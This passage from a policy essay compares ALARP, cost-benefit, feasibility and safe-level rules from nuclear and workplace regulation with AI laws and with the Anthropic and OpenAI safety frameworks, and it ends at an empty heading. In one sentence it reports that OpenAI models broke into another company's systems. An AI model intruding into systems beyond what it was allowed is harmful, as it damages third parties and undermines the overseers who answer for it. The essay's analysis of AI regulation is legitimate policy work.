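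Public comments on the NRC's proposed radiation rule closed on 31 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still to come. The NRC published a final rule under the same executive order on 3 November, but it concerned hearings on reactor licences (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*). The radiation rule still appeared to be a proposal in early December.

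### The British reforms

Fingleton's review, published in November 2025, made 47 recommendations. Its best-known example is the £700m that Hinkley Point C has spent on protecting fish from its cooling system. This covers £500m for special water intakes, £150m for a system that returns fish to the sea and £50m for underwater speakers that scare them away. Fingleton reports that these measures would save, on average, less than one salmon and one sea trout a year, plus 6 river lamprey, 18 allis shad and up to 528 twaite shad.

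However, Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, attributes almost the same savings to the speakers alone. Over a 60-year operating life, the highest estimate comes to about 33,000 fish, which is roughly £21,000 per fish if the whole £700m is counted, but £1,500 if only the speakers are.

The fish measures are also poor evidence against ALARP, because they come from laws protecting natural habitats. Under those laws, a developer must show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that a project will not harm a protected site. This requirement is closer to a safe-level rule than to a duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

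In another example, Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters to its reactor design, which reduced radiation exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If Fingleton means the public limit, the benefit under the no-threshold model is 1 death avoided per 200 million people exposed for a year. Valuing a life at about £2m makes the filters worth about a penny a year to each person. Fingleton does not give their price, but it is hard to see how they could have passed even a generous test of gross disproportion.

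Neither the filters nor the argument over lifting fuel stopped the project. British regulators approved the design in 2017. In 2019, Hitachi suspended its plan to build the reactors in Wales after failing to agree on financing with the government, and it withdrew the following year.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had more success when it challenged the earthquake protection planned for a new building, saving about £94m and nine months. This suggests that existing law allows proportionate decisions if a company is willing to argue for them.

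Fingleton proposes that the government, not regulators, define what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. Ministers would also direct regulators to treat risks at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as meeting the duty, unless there were strong reasons not to. The legal duty now continues below that level, so this change would give ALARP something close to an endpoint.

He would also replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". In practice, he says, nuclear regulators require costs to be ten times the benefits before a company can refuse a precaution for a risk at the upper end of the tolerable range, but only equal to the benefits at the lower end. Under his test, the decision would depend on the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, and the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution. It would also depend on official guidance and whether the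 precaution might prevent "a desirable activity".

The last factor would bring something like a survival limit into British law. It could help if a minor precaution threatened a plant that would prevent many deaths from air pollution. But Fingleton would apply it even where a precaution only affects how or how much an activity is done, and most companies consider their activities desirable. Since he proposes to clarify the general Health and Safety at Work Act, the change could also weaken protection in industries that have none of nuclear power's problems.

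The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), and promised in *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only ten recommendations by late September. The government's new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

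ONR has moved faster on the parts it controls. It published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement, and consulted on new safety assessment principles, with a final version due in December 2026 (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026)). In early December, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told Parliament that his department had begun implementing the review, although some recommendations still needed changes to legislation or regulations (UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*). British employers still have to show gross disproportion until the government changes the test.

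### What replaced nuclear power

A safety duty that stops nuclear plants from being built or forces them to close can lead to more deaths if people burn more fossil fuel instead. Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, which shut about half its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly power plant data to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It put the total cost at about $12bn a year, which the version published in 2022 lowered to between €3bn and €8bn.

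Supporters of the phase-out can point out that German coal use fell over the following decade while wind and solar power grew. The same wind and solar power could have replaced even more coal if the reactors had kept running, so this does not refute the study. But the study's estimate assumes that Germany would have built as much renewable power without the phase-out, which is open to question.

The phase-out also removed the risk of a German nuclear accident. To make up for 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have had to prevent one accident every ten years that would have killed 11,000 people. A 2005 report by United Nations agencies and the affected governments estimated that Chernobyl could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Other estimates run to tens of thousands, but even with death tolls that high, the closures would make up for the deaths only if serious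 accidents were far more frequent than they have been.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident itself.

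Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found a similar effect in summer. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), they linked the government's electricity-saving campaign to additional deaths on very hot days, which they attributed mainly to reduced use of air conditioning. Both studies are persuasive evidence that the sudden loss of electricity was dangerous. But Japan could have prevented some of these deaths by subsidising electricity for vulnerable people or exempting them from the campaign, so the shutdowns were not the only cause.

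Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) produced a much larger estimate, calculating that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. They multiplied the electricity involved by average death rates for each fuel, which is simpler than modelling how individual plants would have run. Their figure estimates what a different energy policy could have achieved, not what would have happened if the reactors had simply stayed open.

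All these studies concern reactors that already existed. The effect of never building one is harder to estimate because other companies have years to provide an alternative. Fingleton calculates that one of Hinkley Point C's two reactors could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. If wind farms and batteries would otherwise have supplied that electricity, the benefit would be much smaller.

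As with rail fares, British regulators leave these effects to the government, which can weigh them when it decides how much nuclear risk to tolerate. To do so, the government needs a realistic estimate of what people would use instead of nuclear power. These effects do not justify leaving out a cheap precaution at a plant that would go ahead even with the added cost, because fossil fuels would not replace that plant.

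## What AI laws and company policies say about the cost of safety

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely state how much a developer must spend on safety. The European Union comes closest, with a duty to reduce the risks of certain AI systems as far as technically feasible. California and New York mainly require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety policies and follow them. These developers are therefore often required to do only what their own policies commit them to. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have both written policies that may let them do less if their rivals do less.

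### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to education, jobs and essential services or help the police. In the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act, Article 9 did not mention cost. It required the companies providing these systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and to ensure that the remaining risk was "judged acceptable".

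The legal researchers Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) explain in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the phrase came from EU law on medical devices. Under that law, however, manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For example, an electrosurgical tool would be safer at low power but would no longer work. The AI proposal left out this qualification.

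The Commission had also taken a strict view of the phrase before. In 2010, it objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" much like the British ALARP duty. A clarification to the standard then stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk without "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify medical devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and one trade publication advised companies to put any economic analysis in a separate document.

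Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a duty to ignore cost is unworkable and encourages companies to hide their calculations. This is plausible, since a company can always add one more test. But complaints and consultants' advice do not show that the strict rule made devices more dangerous or kept useful ones off the market.

In practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" precautions as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible, and the researchers expected certifiers to do the same for AI. They thought the term meant little more than good industry practice, which companies can change for commercial reasons. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If leading companies' practice defines the legal duty, competition between them can weaken that duty.

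### The case for ALARP and the final text

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the law's requirements to depend on what a precaution costs, how much it reduces the system's usefulness and whether the risk is large enough to matter. They mainly supported amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, but suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" if the negotiators could not agree.

One argument for applying the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test to AI is that it gives safety more weight than cost, especially when the risk is large. That would be useful for a technology with a small chance of doing enormous harm. Risk managers also already understand the test.

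The negotiators did not adopt ALARP. The table compares the Commission's and Parliament's drafts with the final wording, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 9* as it stood in July 2026.

| Text | How far to reduce risk | Remaining risk | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" | None on cost |
| Parliament, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Weigh precautions against the system's benefits |
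| Final Article 9 | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" | Covers only risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" reduce |

The final text takes its main test from Parliament but drops "reasonably" from the judgment about remaining risk. It also leaves out Parliament's requirements to weigh precautions against benefits and, where relevant, to involve experts and outside stakeholders. The qualification in the last column came from the EU's Council, which represents national governments. The Council also wanted to limit the whole article to risks "most likely to occur", which could have excluded unlikely catastrophes, but the final article has no such limit.

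Article 9 therefore combines technological feasibility with something like a safe-level rule. A provider must do what is technically possible, and the remaining risk must also be acceptable. Unlike OSHA's rule, Article 9 has no explicit exception for duties an industry cannot afford, and it does not require anyone to find a significant risk first.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients need urgent care, and the system makes 20 serious errors a year, each causing €200,000 of harm. A redesign costing €1m a year would prevent ten of them, a benefit of €2m. A further redesign costing €5m a year would prevent one more. The cost-benefit rule requires only the first redesign. ALARP also requires only the first, because the second costs 25 times its benefit, but Article 9, read literally, requires both.

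The article's paragraph on how far to reduce risks refers only to what is technically feasible. The word "reasonably" appears in the paragraph on which risks the article covers, so it is a weaker basis for the provider to argue that nobody can "reasonably" prevent the last error for €5m. The provider would have a stronger argument from the article's requirements for "appropriate and targeted" measures and "an appropriate balance" in applying them. These phrases leave room for proportionality but do not specify how much cost is too much.

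The article also does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or set a numerical limit comparable to HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Under the Commission's proposal, providers would normally have certified their own compliance. A company that wanted to save money could therefore call a risk acceptable without admitting that cost had influenced the decision, much as an American administrator could under the Clean Air Act.

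ALARP alone would not have solved this problem. British inspectors rely heavily on good practice too, though HSE decides what counts as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised that Europe would need similar guidance from a regulator with political legitimacy, and that the people affected would need a say. These needs matter more than the choice between "reasonably practicable" and "technically feasible".

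Companies have more time before these questions become pressing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. These frontier models are not automatically high-risk systems. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or mention cost.

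The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance, fills part of the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance how they will judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. This resembles a safe-level rule in that a company that cannot reduce the risk enough has to stop, but the company largely chooses the level itself, whereas Congress or EPA sets it for pesticides and air pollution.

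The Code also says that effort should be proportionate to the risk and that smaller companies may comply in simpler ways. A start-up can reasonably ask for less paperwork, but its size is a poor reason to let it expose the public to more danger. British inspectors would not consider the company's size.

Developers keep their legal commitments partly separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's general approach to specific regulatory obligations. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law requires more than its own policy. A company that relaxes its voluntary policy because of competition must still meet its legal duties, however loosely the law defines them.

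### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or list the safeguards a model needs. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

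New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have interpreted "unreasonable" by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, as Judge Hand did for the barge. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that prohibition and largely follows California's disclosure model.

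Neither law needs an exception for cost or competition, because neither requires a particular level of safety. None of the four rules describes these laws well, because they enforce whatever level the developer has chosen. A company that promises strict safeguards must therefore do more to comply than a rival that promises little. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, although customers, employees and the press may pressure it to promise more.

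Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can compare policies, and a developer that quietly ignores its own policy may break the law. But if the law had only required vinyl chloride manufacturers to publish and follow exposure limits they set themselves, they could have complied while their workers developed cancer.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic's policy once resembled a safe-level rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy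 matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic explains its reasoning more fully in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

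The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards for these models, and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

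The gap between what Anthropic thinks developers should do and what it plans to do itself is much wider for AI that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse it. But Anthropic's own plan is mainly security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, better testing and published risk reports. Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

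Anthropic does promise to act in three situations involving competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses this research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
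| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its overall risk reduction at least matches theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most. If Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic lacks information, because both require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Under the British duty, by contrast, when the evidence is uncertain, the company has to justify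 leaving out a precaution.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This flexibility is valuable if the company's leaders are cautious, but it does not oblige them to pause when pausing would be expensive.

### Marginal risk and total benefit

The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that its own models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. Suppose each of five developers adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one developer stops alone, the total falls to about 4%, or falls by less if its customers move to a careless rival. Each of the five could use this argument to continue, leaving the danger at about 5%, even though a law that stopped them all would remove it.

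This is a version of the substitution argument about nuclear power. That argument was persuasive in Germany because researchers could use plant data to estimate how much coal power replaced the closed reactors. For AI, someone would have to show which competitor would gain from a pause, how quickly, and how much more dangerous its systems are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, so its claims deserve the same scrutiny as an industry's warnings about the cost of regulation.

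If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, its policy requires it to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and report its efforts to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must both approve the report. These steps make the company's reasoning easier to check, but they don't limit the risk it can accept.

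Each risk report also has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The cost-benefit rule instead considers each precaution separately. Suppose a model would bring $10bn in benefits and $4bn in expected harm, and a $100m safeguard would reduce that harm by $1bn. The model would pass a test of total benefits against total harm without the safeguard, but the cost-benefit rule would require the safeguard. Anthropic publishes safety goals that may lead it to adopt the safeguard anyway, but it says these goals are not "hard commitments".

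The policy does not follow the feasibility rule either, because Anthropic can continue without a safeguard even if the industry could easily afford it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

One of the people who pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions specifically mentioned weakening key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the author accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if other developers did not, and holds the company responsible for that impression.

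A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the discussion site LessWrong replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start. The critic thought the old text clearly communicated an unconditional one, so the change was "massive". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that many expect it to make an effort on safety only where this does not interfere much with its business plans.

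The critics are right about the size of the change, even if the old policy permitted it. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is costly, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen. But the company's argument about competition is reasonable. Congress responded to a similar concern in 1970 by holding careful and careless employers to the same safety standards. Anthropic recommends a similar solution for AI, with independent bodies overseeing all relevant frontier developers.

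### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI added a narrower exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It explains the conditions in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
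- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means than the other developer's

These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company. They also require a rival to have already released a dangerous system; a forecast is not enough. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the industry gets more dangerous. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk.

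The clause could also start a downward ratchet, in which the worst performer lowers the standard for everyone else. For example, three developers might all start with safeguards that experts score at 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. If one then released a model that scored 3, the other two could each drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. Fingleton found the opposite effect in Britain, where nuclear regulators sometimes turned the industry's best performance into a new minimum.

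Coggins (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, criticizes the framework more broadly, using a method that compares what safety policies permit with what they claim. The distinction matters for the competitor clause because OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met. A company can behave more cautiously than its policy requires, but the public cannot rely on it to keep doing so.

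OpenAI's recent conduct has been more cautious than the clause might suggest. In August 2026, it held back some training and research after its models broke into another company's systems and a forthcoming model approached a critical level of cyber capability. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If the new framework keeps the competitor clause, OpenAI could treat a rival's failure to pay for similar monitoring as a reason to cut back its own.

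## Applying the four rules to costly AI safety work

A legislature could go beyond California's and New York's disclosure laws and use any of the four rules from older industries to set how far AI developers must reduce risk. The leading developers could pay for much more safety work. The harder problem is that nobody can measure how much most of that work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

### What safety work costs

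A frontier developer's safety costs include staff and computing power. The developer also loses sales if safeguards make a product slower or lead it to refuse harmless requests. Delaying a release postpones revenue, and cancelling it can waste the money spent on training the model.

Staff are probably not the largest cost. If Anthropic employed 1,000 safety researchers at $1m a year each, they would cost $1bn a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8bn. At that rate, the researchers would cost about 1.5% of annual revenue.

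Computing could cost much more. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly adds about 20% in computing overhead. The same overhead on all of Anthropic's spending would cost $1.8bn every six months, or 11% of revenue. The real figure would probably be lower, because a company does not have to monitor all its computing so closely.

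Delay may be the largest cost for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month. If a one-month pause postponed all of that growth by a month, the company would lose roughly $2bn in a quarter with that much revenue. This estimate is crude. The loss could be much smaller, because existing models would keep attracting customers during a pause, or larger if customers left for a rival and never returned.

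A company that pauses training can still use the computing power it has already paid for. OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused some of its training in August 2026, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A developer could also use the idle chips to serve customers.

### What a developer can afford

For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, OSHA's threshold of 1% of revenue comes to $168m a quarter, or about $670m a year. All the costs estimated above would exceed it, so OSHA would look more closely.

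OSHA's other threshold, 10% of profit, is much harder to apply. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's net loss as $80.7bn. But $72.4bn of that was an accounting charge reflecting the company's rising value, according to The Indian Express, and its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693m. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent over the same period.

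A regulator who used operating profit would therefore have had nothing to measure in June. By September, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8bn for the quarter, and 10% of that is $185m. The two thresholds would then have been almost the same. Whether a safety duty applies should not depend on one good quarter.

For a young company, the money it has raised is a better guide to survival than its profit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141bn and still has $131bn. If "feasible" meant whatever investors are willing to fund, however, the limit would be unstable. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5tn in late October, down from roughly $2tn a week earlier. That drop is about a hundred times the cost of a $5bn safety programme.

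The test would also be circular. Investors are paying for growth, so a duty that slowed growth would reduce the funding that made the duty affordable. The most effective precautions could therefore be the first to count as infeasible.

A company can also make itself unable to pay. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807bn on computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, though some of the agreements are conditional. An early version of its safety policy promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that Anthropic later removed this promise, which no other company they reviewed had made. A regulator should be wary of accepting spending commitments as an excuse, because a developer could then escape a duty to pause by signing contracts that it can only honour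 by continuing.

### One company or the whole industry

The feasibility rule protects an industry as a whole, whereas developers usually worry about their own position in it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its IPO filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to automate its research. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company also warns that the same automation could make its models advance faster than its safety work.

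Under OSHA's approach, Anthropic's fear of losing to competitors alone would not excuse it from the duty. If a law required every developer to prove that automated research was safe before relying on it, Anthropic would not fall behind competitors under the same law. This is a strong reason to impose costly duties by law rather than leave them to each company.

But the distinction between company and industry is less clear in AI than in textiles. The failure of a few mills among hundreds barely affected competition. If two of only five frontier developers failed, competition would change a great deal, so the survival limit might protect them. The result would also depend on how the regulator defined the industry. Meta can fund its AI work from advertising, while a company that sells only AI cannot. If the regulator assessed both kinds of company together, it could set a stricter standard,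 but that might leave the market to a few large technology companies.

### A $5bn safety programme

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill 10 million people. A programme of testing, monitoring and security costing $5bn a year would halve that chance to 1 in 10,000, saving 1,000 lives a year on average at $5m each. If regulators value a life at $10m, both the cost-benefit rule and the gross disproportion rule require the developer to pay for the programme.

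If the danger were a tenth as large to begin with, and the programme lowered it by only 1 in 100,000, the programme would save an average of 100 lives a year at $50m each. It would fail the cost-benefit test, and its cost would also be more than three times the benefit, so neither rule would require it. The table shows the results for other probabilities, including those under the ratio of ten that British nuclear inspectors start from when the risk to the public is high.

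| Reduction in yearly chance of disaster | Cost per expected life saved | Cost-benefit rule | Gross disproportion, ratio of 3 | Gross disproportion, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5m | Required | Required | Required |
| 1 in 30,000 | $15m | Not required | Required | Required |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50m | Not required | Not required | Required |
| 1 in 1 million | $500m | Not required | Not required | Not required |

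The duty ends at a risk reduction of 1 in 20,000 under the cost-benefit rule, 1 in 60,000 with a ratio of three, and 1 in 200,000 with a ratio of ten. A developer could not determine by experiment whether its work reduces risk by more or less than these amounts.

Under the British burden of proof, a developer that cannot rule out a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 has not shown that the programme's cost is grossly disproportionate. This works well when the credible estimates cover a limited range. But if one expert estimates the danger at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a billion, the regulator would have to decide which estimate to take seriously.

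The result under the feasibility rule is the same at each of these probabilities, as long as the risk is significant. $5bn is about 7% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate and about 4% of the cash the company holds. A company in that position could pay this amount each year for several years without failing, even if it earned no profit. The rule is attractive for AI because finance directors can estimate costs much better than scientists can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

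However, the usual tests might not count this risk as significant. A disaster that killed 10 million people would kill about 1 in 800 of the world's population. If the disaster had a 1-in-5,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would be 1 in 4 million. HSE usually requires no further precautions when that risk is below 1 in a million. A law on catastrophic AI risk therefore has to set a limit that accounts for how many people could die together. HSE's existing limit for large accidents is 1 in 5,000 a year, the same as the chance in this example, but it was written with 50 deaths in mind.

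A safe-level rule would probably be much stricter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which regulators in several countries accept a yearly chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Even after spending $5bn, the developer would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster 10,000 times as large, so it would have to find much better safeguards or stop.

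### Using ALARP and risk thresholds for AI

British-style weighing can work for AI when people can measure its errors. Researchers from HSE and several universities demonstrate this in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) with a model that inspects X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model missed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds weakened by small holes. The researchers also estimated what repairs and failures would cost, and assumed that a human inspector would charge £350 an image and make no mistakes.

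They could then calculate when to use the model. One option was for the model to screen every image and send only suspected serious defects to a person. If cracks were the only defect, this option would be the cheapest when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. An engineer can check that percentage, count further errors and revise the decision.

No such record exists for the worst dangers of frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no relevant historical data on people losing control of AI systems. It describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify.

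Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that means a model needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think this is sensible for now because companies can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help set the thresholds. Risk estimates would inform decisions but not settle them, and would become more important as they became more reliable.

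This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how much to spend on safeguards. Two companies could agree that a model had crossed a capability threshold and still disagree about whether its safeguards were worth $100m or $5bn. Koessler and colleagues describe how many other industries settle such questions the way HSE does, by setting an upper limit on risk and applying ALARP below it. They also report the criticism that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

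In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose ALARP as an answer to a different problem. They study safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would seem infinite, and no model could pass an ordinary risk assessment. They argue that ALARP eases this difficulty because a company can proceed once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

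ALARP does not solve the problem on its own. If the harm is infinite, no cost can be disproportionate to it, so the duty never ends. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today makes the harm finite, but if each life is valued at $10m and costs can be up to three times the benefit, a $5bn programme would be compulsory even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by just 1 in 48 million. Feakins and colleagues offer no figures that would show where a developer could stop.

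Their stronger point is that safety work should begin early, and they criticise AI researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout its design, including how to test it. Applied to AI, this would extend the duty to decisions about what to train and how, when a company can still change course without abandoning a finished product.

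Someone also has to decide whether a cost is disproportionate. According to Feakins and colleagues, the company that owns the risk decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, HSE inspectors can challenge that decision, usually by comparing it with good practice. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI does not yet have the regulations and industry standards needed for such a comparison. Without them, a developer could use ALARP as another way to approve its own choices.

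Ziosi and colleagues describe another method, called "risk bearing capacity", that could easily make this worse. It measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. That may be useful to shareholders, but a company could survive a disaster that killed many people outside it.

A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation. A limit announced in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable, but it gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate of that risk.

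Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different steps of a possible attack, so that no one can easily adjust the final answer. For a biological attack, the assessors might separately consider planning, obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. However, honest mistakes could multiply across the steps. If each of the five assessors estimated half the true chance of success for their step, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low. In the $5bn example, a tenfold error was enough to change the verdict.

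### The pauses of 2026

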